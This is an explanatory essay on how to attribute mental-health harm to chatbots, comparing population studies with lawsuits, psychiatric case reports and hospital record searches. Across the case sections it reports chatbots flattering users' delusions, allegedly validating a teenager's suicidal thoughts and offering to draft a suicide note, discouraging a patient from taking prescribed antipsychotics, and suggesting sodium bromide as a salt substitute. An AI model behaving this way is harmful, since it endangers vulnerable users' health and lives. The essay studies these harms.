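# Attributing mental-health harm to chatbots: population studies and individual cases

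## Two kinds of evidence and two questions about cause

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini mainly to look things up and get work done, but many also talk to them about their moods, relationships and troubles. Over the past few years, families, clinicians and researchers have blamed chatbots for several kinds of mental-health harm, from loneliness to suicide. Some of the evidence concerns one named person, while the rest consists of averages over hundreds or thousands of anonymous people. It is easy to use one kind of evidence for a conclusion that only the other could support.

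In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI after his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life (Mills Rodrigo, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, 2026). When someone dies after using a chatbot, the chat log can show what the user disclosed and when, what the chatbot replied, and whether it ever pointed to a crisis line. That may be enough to show that the product behaved badly, but not that the user would have lived without it.

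In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, but the researchers found no change in emotional state or general well-being that they could distinguish from chance. Because they assigned users to the groups at random, the result supports the causal claim that two weeks without AI made these users slightly less lonely on average. Nobody can tell from the result which users became less lonely because they abstained. The result also can't be extended to suicide, which is far too rare for a trial of this size to measure an effect on it.

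The log, like clinical reports and court filings, is case-level evidence, which describes what happened to one identified person. The trial is population-level evidence, which shows how often an outcome occurs, or how high scores are, in groups with different exposure, but not which individuals were harmed.

A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average, so an effect of 0.1 standard deviations means that a group's average moved by a tenth of that spread. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size takes a person from the exact middle of the range to about the 46th percentile. Hardly anyone would notice the change in themselves, but it could still matter across a whole population. If everyone became lonelier by the same amount, the share of people above a very high score would rise from 2.3 percent to about 2.9 percent, or some six million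 more people in every billion. Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly over so many people that nobody can trace a single instance with confidence. A two-week trial of paid volunteers can't settle whether chatbots cause such harm.

Lawyers in drug and chemical cases have long separated two questions about cause. General causation is whether an exposure can cause an outcome at all, and specific causation is whether it caused the outcome in a particular person. For example, smoking can cause lung cancer, but some smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway. Population studies mostly address general causation, and case files mostly address specific causation. Specific causation requires general causation, so if chatbots could never bring on a psychotic episode, a chatbot could not have brought on a particular person's episode, even if the chat log seemed to show that it did.

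### Cause as a comparison

To say that a chatbot caused a death is to say that, without the chatbot, the person would not have died when they did. A causal claim in this sense is a comparison between what happened and a course of events that never took place.

"Otherwise" could mean several things. The user might have had no chatbot, used one that broke off the conversation and urged them to call someone, or spent the same nights on an internet forum. Zhao and colleagues compared using AI assistants with going without. A family that sues over a chatbot's replies may have a narrower comparison in mind, between the product as it was and a safer version. Even if chatbots are harmless on average compared with no chatbot, they could still be much more dangerous than they need to be.

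Whichever comparison one picks, only one side of it can be observed, because a person either used the chatbot or did not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Even with a complete log, a full medical history and testimony from everyone who knew the user, how the user would have fared otherwise would still be a matter of judgement.

Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem either. In Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026), a survey of 496 Americans, 10 percent said that talking with chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5 percent said that it had made it worse, and 45 percent reported no change. These answers are useful as a record of how people feel about the technology. But to answer correctly, respondents would have to know how lonely they would be now if they had never used a chatbot, which they can't observe.

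If chance alone decides who uses a chatbot, researchers can estimate its average effect by comparing users with non-users. The two groups should otherwise differ only by luck, so the non-users' outcomes can stand in for what would have happened to the users without the chatbot. The comparison doesn't reveal the effect on any individual.

### Users and non-users in an invented study

Most studies of chatbots do not randomly assign people to use one. They compare people who chose to use a chatbot with people who did not. An example with invented figures shows how this comparison can mislead. Suppose researchers follow 20,000 adults for a year and count how many become depressed.

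| Became depressed during the year | Chatbot users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 600 of 10,000 (6%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) |
| People with earlier depression | 480 of 4,000 (12%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| People without earlier depression | 120 of 6,000 (2%) | 160 of 8,000 (2%) |

Absolute risk is the chance of the outcome in a group. In the top row, it is 6 percent for users and 4 percent for non-users. Relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, here 6 divided by 4, or 1.5. A newspaper could truthfully report that users had a 50 percent higher risk, or that two more users than non-users in every hundred became depressed, but the two reports would give readers rather different impressions.

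The rarer an outcome is, the smaller the absolute increase in risk from a given relative risk. For one that affects one person in 100,000, a relative risk of 1.5 adds five cases per million users. No ordinary survey would detect that increase, but among a billion users it would mean 5,000 more cases.

The background rate is how often the outcome would occur without the exposure, and the obvious first estimate of it is the 4 percent rate among non-users. Real background rates of mental illness are high, so coincidence is common. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study in which 18.1 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2023. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) estimated from a national survey that 19.2 percent of those aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice. The age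 ranges don't quite match, but if the two were unrelated, about one young person in thirty would still have had a depressive episode and asked a chatbot for advice.

In the lower rows of the table, users and non-users with earlier depression fare exactly alike, and so do those without it. The gap in the top row exists only because 40 percent of the users had been depressed before, against 20 percent of the non-users. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both exposure and outcome and so distorts the link between them. Confounding can also hide a real harm, for instance if healthier people take up chatbots first.

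Researchers can split a table only by what they have measured, and a survey may miss a recent bereavement or a bad home life. This is why Zhao and colleagues argue that observational studies cannot separate AI's effects from existing differences in people's social lives.

Reverse causation is a separate problem, in which the outcome leads to the exposure. If some of the 600 users became depressed in March and turned to a chatbot in April, the top row would still count them as depressed users. Interviews for Hopelab's *Lessons From The Field* (2026) give good reason to think this happens. Several teenagers and young adults said they took their struggles to a chatbot to avoid burdening friends and family who had stress of their own.

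McBain and colleagues report a result with the same ambiguity. Young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the previous six months had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot for mental-health advice (the odds are the chance of having used one divided by the chance of not having used one). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.18 to 3.03. The method for calculating such an interval would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The interval accounts only for chance in who was sampled, so confounding can shift all of it away from the effect that researchers want to know.

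The most likely explanation for the 1.89 is that distress leads young people to both doctors and chatbots. Some may have seen a doctor because a chatbot told them to. Chatbot use may also have made a few of them worse before they saw a doctor. Because the survey questioned everyone only once, its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The outcomes in dispute

Suicide, including attempts and suicidal thoughts, draws the most attention, followed by delusions (false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence) and mania (abnormally high mood and energy, often with little sleep). Mills Rodrigo mentions a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security. Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis but an informal term for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen with chatbot use.

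Depression is easier to measure. Researchers usually use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire about how often nine symptoms have troubled a person over the past two weeks. Scores range from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the common threshold for probable depression. Researchers also measure loneliness by questionnaire. They have no equally settled measure of dependence, which is roughly an attachment to the chatbot that a person can't cut back even as it displaces other parts of their life.

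The whole field has trouble measuring harm. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026) reports on a panel that thought chatbots were probably harming people, though nobody could measure how much. One panellist, the psychiatrist John Torous, noted that researchers have no list of the harms and no standard methods for measuring them, and that many focus on suicide while less severe but still significant problems go unstudied. The panel's view that chatbots are probably causing harm is expert judgement and should be given some weight, but not a great deal.

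Governments face the same gap. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI risks in general. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Any count of chatbots' effects must also include their claimed benefits. Mental health care is scarce, and in a study that Mills Rodrigo cites, 40 percent of adolescents with a major depressive episode received no treatment. The National Academy of Medicine panel credited ChatGPT and Gemini with quickly referring distressed users to reliable resources. It also said that a simulated relationship might help someone lonely or marginalised, but warned that it could displace human relationships. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7 percent of the young people who had sought mental health advice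 from a chatbot rated it somewhat or very helpful.

The wider public is more pessimistic. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans were more likely to think chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress than to think they help. For loneliness, 39 percent said chatbots hurt and 19 percent said they help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Neither figure measures an effect, because neither satisfied users nor the worried public can see how users would have fared without the chatbot.

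Benefits and harms can also cancel out in population totals. If chatbots prevented some suicides and contributed to an equal number of others, the total would not change, but the families of those who died would still have a case.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT is the biggest source of exposure. In the second half of 2026 it reached 1.2 billion active users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). The number of people is probably lower, because someone with multiple accounts, devices or cookies can be counted more than once. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own research, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) also discusses it. Google claims more than 750 million users for Gemini, but many of them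 presumably use ChatGPT as well, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

Surveys give a better idea of how people use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter did so daily. One in ten used them for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship (4 percent, according to The Next Web, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

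Younger people often use chatbots this way without telling anyone. McBain and colleagues' figure of 19.2 percent, or about 8.2 million Americans, was up from 13.1 percent in a similar survey a year before, according to The Washington Times (2026). About 43 percent of these users sought such advice at least monthly, and 63 percent had told nobody. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people in several countries, a third said they had an AI companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*).

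British figures look much higher than those for American adults. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31 percent of regular users turn to AI for personal and emotional support. According to eWEEK's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that one in three citizens do so, with nearly 10 percent doing so weekly and 4 percent daily. Differences in the survey questions may explain much of the gap. The Oxford percentage covers only regular users, and its "support" includes asking for help with decisions. The Security Institute also counted companionship and social interaction.

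Even people who confide in a chatbot usually use it mostly for other things. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages. A study that compares users with non-users is therefore mostly comparing people who want help with searching and writing with people who don't. Sorting people by emotional use measures something more relevant to the alleged harm, but it is also more likely to single out people who were already struggling before they used a chatbot.

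## What individual cases can show

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers are the best-known attempts to show that a chatbot harmed a particular user. Both families rely heavily on chat logs, but they give different accounts of how the harm happened.

### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, a service where users talk with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, the company's founders and Google. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*, as Dawn reported, and that it had enticed him into sexualised exchanges, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. She also said the bot told him to "come home", according to Fortune (2025). In her account, the harm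 developed gradually through his attachment to the chatbot, and no single reply explains his death.

Character Technologies answered that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, including the wrongful-death claim (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot caused any harm.

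The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could weigh Garcia's explanation of the death against any other. They also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and ABC17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Joe Wilkins, a reporter at Futurism, guessed that the companies feared a trial would expose their internal communications.

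Adam Raine's case depends more on particular replies. He discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he died in April 2025. His parents allege that it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, told him how to hide evidence of a failed attempt and offered to draft a suicide note, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide* (2025). Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

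Adam's parents compare ChatGPT with a trusted human and with a safer version of itself. The Los Angeles Times (2025) quotes their claim that a trusted human might have urged Adam to get professional help, while ChatGPT "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place". They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. They add that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. The comparison with a safer product is easier to support because the family can name the missing feature, whereas nobody knows whether Adam would have confided in a person if he had not had ChatGPT.

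On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. In its formal answer that November, it denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both sides could be describing the log accurately, since a chatbot can recommend a crisis line one day and offer to draft a suicide note another. The 100 referrals count against the idea that ChatGPT simply encouraged Adam, but they also suggest that it repeatedly detected signs of danger and continued the conversation anyway. His earlier suicidal thoughts are a stronger reply on the question of cause, since they make it more likely that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. They don't settle the question, because someone already at risk may also be easier to influence.

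No jury has decided between these accounts either. In early 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 by December, and that OpenAI was arguing that product liability law doesn't cover ChatGPT because it is a service.

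### Two patients and their other risk factors

Doctors who publish case reports can examine the patient, and they have less reason than a plaintiff or a defendant to favour one explanation. Their reports on chatbots so far describe many competing causes.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to a British emergency department after about a week of strange behaviour. He believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it. He had been talking intensively with ChatGPT, and he later gave the doctors a transcript. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply was "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT replied that mania usually comes with a loss of insight,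 and treated his question as a sign that he still had insight.

The doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused it, telling the doctors that the chatbot's advice had influenced him. They detained him under mental health law, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He agreed to take olanzapine in hospital, and over his two weeks there his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded.

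But the episode began after he took psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a single event. He then slept about five hours in six nights. He also had gambling debts and stress at work. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl in London who had not slept for a week. She was confused, had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms cleared within three weeks of intensive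 treatment at home, which included olanzapine.

She too had other risk factors. Aquilina lists a probable viral illness, highly caffeinated energy drinks, pressure at school, past bullying, earlier depressive symptoms and a family history of mood disorder. About two months after the episode she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The diagnosis makes it more plausible that she would have had a manic episode at some point anyway, though perhaps not that month.

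The girl later recalled staying up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. Lost sleep can trigger mania in people who are prone to it, so the chatbot might have harmed her by being absorbing, even if every reply was sensible. Or perhaps mania was already keeping her awake, and she talked to the chatbot because no one else was up. That would be reverse causation in a single patient, and even a log with the time of every message might not show which explanation is correct.

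### How doctors judge a suspected drug reaction

Doctors have faced this problem with medicines for decades. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, they consider the timing, whether the drug could plausibly cause the illness, and what else might explain it. They then check whether the patient improved after stopping the drug, and whether the illness came back when the patient restarted it.

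The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its database of drug reactions, turned these questions into categories. A reaction is "certain" only if the timing fits, neither disease nor another drug can explain it, and the patient recovered in a plausible way after stopping the drug. It must also be a recognised kind of drug effect, and if restarting the drug was necessary as a test, the reaction must have returned. A "probable" reaction requires no restart, but other explanations must be unlikely. If another cause could explain the illness equally well, the link is "possible".

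The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, replaces these judgements with a total score from ten questions. A score of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". It was not designed for chatbots, but most of its questions can be applied to them. Here is a generous scoring of the chatbot's role in Shah and Morrin's case.

| Question | Evidence in this case | Points |
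|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this reaction? | No conclusive ones | 0 |
| Did the reaction follow the exposure? | The conversation ran alongside the symptoms, but their exact order is unclear | 2 at most |
| Did the patient improve after stopping? | Yes, while also taking medication and sleeping again | 1 |
| Did the reaction return on restarting? | Nobody tested this | 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes: drugs and lack of sleep | −1 |
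| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | Psychiatrists observed the mania | 1 |

The other four questions, on placebos, the amount of drug in the blood, the effect of changing the dose, and reactions to earlier exposures, add no points here. The total is 3, or "possible", and would be 1 without the two points for timing.

Psilocybin would score only about 4 on the same evidence, because there are other possible causes in its case too. It would get one point more than the chatbot because earlier reports link it to mania. The two scores therefore differ only on general causation, and evidence about that has to come from outside the case.

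The improvement on stopping is also weaker evidence than its point suggests. The man's chatbot use fell at the same time as the drugs wore off, his sleep returned and the olanzapine took effect. During a later stay in a private hospital, he stopped taking olanzapine and still recovered, which rules out continued medication as the whole explanation but doesn't show how much the restriction on ChatGPT helped.

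Restarting chatbot use would be more informative. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises a case that comes close to this, which Pierre and colleagues reported in 2025. A 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after about two sleepless nights with a chatbot. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotics, but her symptoms returned when she was using AI after stopping the medication. In a clean test she would have stayed on the medication and changed only her chatbot use, but no responsible doctor would arrange that for someone who had just recovered from psychosis.

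After a suicide, assessors can't observe whether the person improves when chatbot use stops or worsens when it restarts. If they applied the WHO categories literally, they could therefore never rate a chatbot's role in a death like Adam Raine's above "possible", however damning the chat log. That is a limit of the method and shouldn't count in a company's favour.

### What a log adds

A chat log records the exposure word by word, whereas a doctor investigating a drug reaction usually knows the dose and the dates but has to infer what the drug did in the body. Readers of the log can check whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, and count how often particular words appear. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three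 of his son's sessions with ChatGPT.

A full log also protects against selective quotation. In Shah and Morrin's transcript, ChatGPT told the man to get enough sleep, not to quit his job without a plan, and not to release a two-hour recording of his thoughts. Someone who read only the most striking lines would think it had done nothing but encourage him. Shah and Morrin judged ChatGPT highly supportive of his delusions overall, despite this advice, and their judgement is more credible because they report the advice too.

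Chat logs are most useful as evidence of design failure. A chatbot should not discourage a man in an emergency department from taking an antipsychotic his doctors have just prescribed, whatever caused his mania and however many other users got similar replies. His log is evidence only about the version he used, GPT-4o, and later versions may behave better.

One can also try the same words on another chatbot, a test with no equivalent in a drug report. The man did this after recovering and got a reply from a different language model suggesting that he speak to a doctor. One informal trial by a former patient is weak evidence, especially since a chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, but it does suggest that a safer reply was technically feasible.

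Logs can also support narrow causal claims. It is hard to say what caused the man's mania, but ChatGPT probably contributed to his refusal of olanzapine, because it advised against the drug and he gave that advice as a reason for declining it. Abesadze and colleagues describe a similar case from 2026, in which a 19-year-old with psychosis secretly avoided his tablets after a chatbot validated his fear that "all chemicals are poisons". He improved after doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, though they also arranged more human company and less time online.

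The clearest mechanism in the review is poisoning. A 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion, and developed paranoia and hallucinations. Doctors already knew that bromide can cause psychosis, so the only link in doubt is whether the chatbot led him to take it. Nobody has comparable knowledge about whether flattery can cause psychosis, so the case is good evidence that a chatbot's misinformation can lead to psychosis but does not show whether agreeable conversation can.

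Even a complete log leaves out most of a person's life. Shah and Morrin could not see the man's other chats, in which he might have asked for encouragement. A log also doesn't show how the user understood what the chatbot wrote. Setzer might have read "come home" as a romantic line from a fictional character or as an invitation to die, and Garcia's case depends partly on which way he read it.

To judge a chatbot's effect from a chat log, readers also need some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025) discusses a 56-year-old man in Connecticut whose conversations with ChatGPT became steadily more delusional over several months. ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that people were watching him. A psychiatrist who read the transcripts saw a typical course of psychosis, with persecutory and religious delusions. If the course was typical, the psychosis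 might have developed in much the same way without a chatbot.

More chat logs from people who became delusional can't, on their own, show whether chatbots contributed. Abesadze and colleagues cite an analysis by Moore and colleagues of 391,562 messages in such logs, which found persistent flattery and validation. But chatbots also flatter users who stay well. To learn whether flattery is dangerous, researchers would need to compare these logs with those of similar people who never became delusional.

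### Which cases become public

The public mostly learns about cases from the news. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, searched Google News and found 71 articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. They could classify the outcome in 61 articles. It was suicide in 35 of these and psychiatric hospitalisation in 12.

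The review's figure of 57 percent for suicide is a share of 61 articles, not of cases. The abstract calls the 61 "cases", but they must be articles, since there were only 36 cases. A death that five newspapers covered counts five times, while a hospitalisation that one newspaper covered counts once. The same problem affects the finding that 19 of 21 articles about minors involved a death, because those articles may describe far fewer than 21 children.

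Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 reported instances of symptoms appearing or worsening around chatbot use, but their list includes opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 Chinese students and the review by Chung and colleagues. Adding their total to the one in that review would count some people twice.

The news articles also give little information about other possible explanations. Chung and colleagues found that chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, and police or medical documents in one. Only 4 of the 71 explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and in 38 the person's psychiatric history was unknown or unreported. Shah and Morrin needed a medical examination, a drug history and interviews with the patient and those close to him to conclude that the chatbot was probably not the main cause, and few newspaper readers have comparable information.

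Severity plays a large part in which cases become public, because journalists report deaths but not a year of loneliness. Access to the chat log matters too. The London girl's parents found the messages because they had her phone, and a family locked out of an account might never suspect a chatbot. Lawsuits also bring cases to public attention. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues recorded whether there was legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, so at least 59 percent of the full set of 71 did. Lawyers have strong reasons to pick cases in which the chatbot's replies look terrible, and their complaints give journalists quotations and a ready-made story.

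Selective reporting can make chatbot encouragement of suicide look far more common than it is, even if every published case is real and quoted accurately. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 chatbot users die by suicide in a year, and a chatbot encouraged ten of them. If the press publishes logs from eight of those ten and eight of the other 990, a chatbot will have encouraged the suicide in half of the published cases but in only 1 percent of all the deaths.

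Different routes to publication also produce different pictures of the harm. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in a psychiatric journal that catalogued 26 apparent instances of psychosis and only two of depression and suicide, whereas suicide is the main harm in the news articles. The two collections can't both show the true mix of harms, so at least one reflects what its compilers looked for and could find.

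For this reason, no number of cases collected in this way can show how common the harm is. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, and with so many users, some deaths would follow chatbot use by coincidence. Kahlon and colleagues go further and argue that the existing reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That seems right about whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic, because the published patients typically had other risk factors. But it is too strict about whether a chatbot can make an existing illness worse. One convincing case is enough to show that this is possible, and a patient who refuses treatment partly on a chatbot's advice is a fairly convincing one.

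Individual cases also cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. Kahlon and colleagues also describe interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for mental-health support. They reported mostly good experiences, and some said the advice had changed their lives. As with the tragic accounts, nobody can know how these users would have fared without the chatbot.

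## Counting cases in health records and company data

To find out how common a harm is, researchers need to know how many people could have suffered it. They can't get that number from news reports, but a psychiatric service knows how many patients it treated, and OpenAI knows how many people used ChatGPT in a given week. Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have therefore searched medical notes for mentions of chatbots, and OpenAI has searched its users' conversations for signs of crisis.

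### Searching psychiatric notes

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) reports 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. The Danish researchers used records from the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region, where about 1.4 million people live. Between September 2022 and June 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with the service, and their records contained 10.7 million notes. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty variant spellings that ChatGPT had suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers read each note to judge whether it was compatible with harm.

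Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Six patients had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders. The other categories, which included mania, obsessions, depression and anxiety, had fewer than five patients each.

The researchers defined harm broadly. They counted patients whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged, patients who had delusions about chatbots, and patients who used chatbots for compulsive checking or to fixate on calories. A man with delusions about ChatGPT might have had delusions about his television forty years ago. In that case, the chatbot changed what his delusions were about but didn't make his illness worse.

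The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, talking through problems or easing loneliness. Another 20 used them for practical tasks. These counts are not a reliable guide to how common harm was relative to help, because psychiatric staff have more reason to write down a worrying conversation with a chatbot than a pleasant one.

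Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a similar search of the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They used stricter criteria than the Danish team. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and classed a case as AI psychosis only if the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse.

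They found 28 such patients, or about one in 7,700. Another 28 had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. A further 17 had used AI in a neutral way, such as looking up recipes.

The researchers sorted the 28 cases by the part the chatbot seemed to play. They judged that it had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the subject of the delusion in six, and triggered new symptoms in three previously healthy people. One case fitted none of their categories. These labels are rather uncertain. The two raters disagreed on about one case in six, and a third researcher decided those. Even doctors who had interviewed their patients at length struggled to separate a chatbot's influence from that of drugs, lost sleep and family history, and raters working from notes have less information. Changing the judgement on one of the three apparent triggers would alter that count by a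 third.

Of the 28 patients, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 patients who had delusions about AI without recorded use. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors may also ask more questions about an unexplained first episode than about a relapse that long-standing schizophrenia already explains.

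People having a first psychotic episode can already have a psychiatric history. Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first episode and 11 were past it. Sixteen of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, so at least five of the first-episode patients had an earlier stay for some other psychiatric problem.

Doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. The rate rose from about one case every four months to about one a month. However, eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reports that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users to 900 million in a year and a half. That period doesn't exactly match the hospital's, but growth on this scale could explain the whole increase even if GPT-4o was no more dangerous than earlier models. ChatGPT appeared by name in the notes for only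 15 of the 28 cases. Bergson and colleagues accept that their study design cannot show that GPT-4o was responsible.

### What the notes leave out

Staff in the Danish service did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, which helps explain why only one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned one. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic, cites surveys of the German public, the British public and American chatbot users in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of respondents used chatbots for mental health. Those figures may not apply to Danish patients. But if even a tenth of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 5,400 people, and only one in 43 of them would have had a note that mentioned it.

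Many patients don't mention their chatbot use. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental-health advice had told nobody. Kahlon and colleagues point out that some patients mention the chatbot but not what they told it, which leaves the doctor without the most useful evidence. The Danish researchers would also have missed notes about Gemini or Character.AI that didn't contain the word "chatbot", because ChatGPT was the only product they searched for by name.

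In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". Many cases almost certainly did go unrecorded. But multiplying 38 by 43 would not give a sound estimate of the true number, because staff probably record alarming chatbot use far more often than harmless use. Harmful cases could therefore be much less undercounted than chatbot use in general.

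The number of Danish notes mentioning chatbots also rose over time. Østergaard thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff. Awareness makes the count more complete, but it makes the trend hard to interpret, since recorded cases would rise even if the true number stayed the same. It might also lead to overcounting, because a psychiatrist who has just read about AI psychosis is more likely to ask about chatbots and perhaps more likely to blame one.

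Neither study has an unexposed group. To calculate a relative risk, researchers would need to know how many patients used chatbots, how many did not, and how many in each group became psychotic or got worse. The two hospital searches provide only an incomplete count of users who got worse. Vanderbilt's 17 neutral users can't serve as a comparison group, because they had used AI and all of them had psychotic disorders. If chatbot users were no more likely than anyone else to become psychotic, a search of the notes could still have found the same 28 patients.

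The Danish researchers say that their notes are not evidence of a causal effect and do not show how often harm occurs. Østergaard nevertheless argues that enough is now known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This is sensible advice for patients, since the danger is plausible and caution has little downside for them, but his study did not measure that risk.

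### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI can see conversations that patients never mention to a doctor, although it can't diagnose the people who wrote them. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of three kinds of trouble. The last column applies these percentages to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, as Platformer did.

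| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
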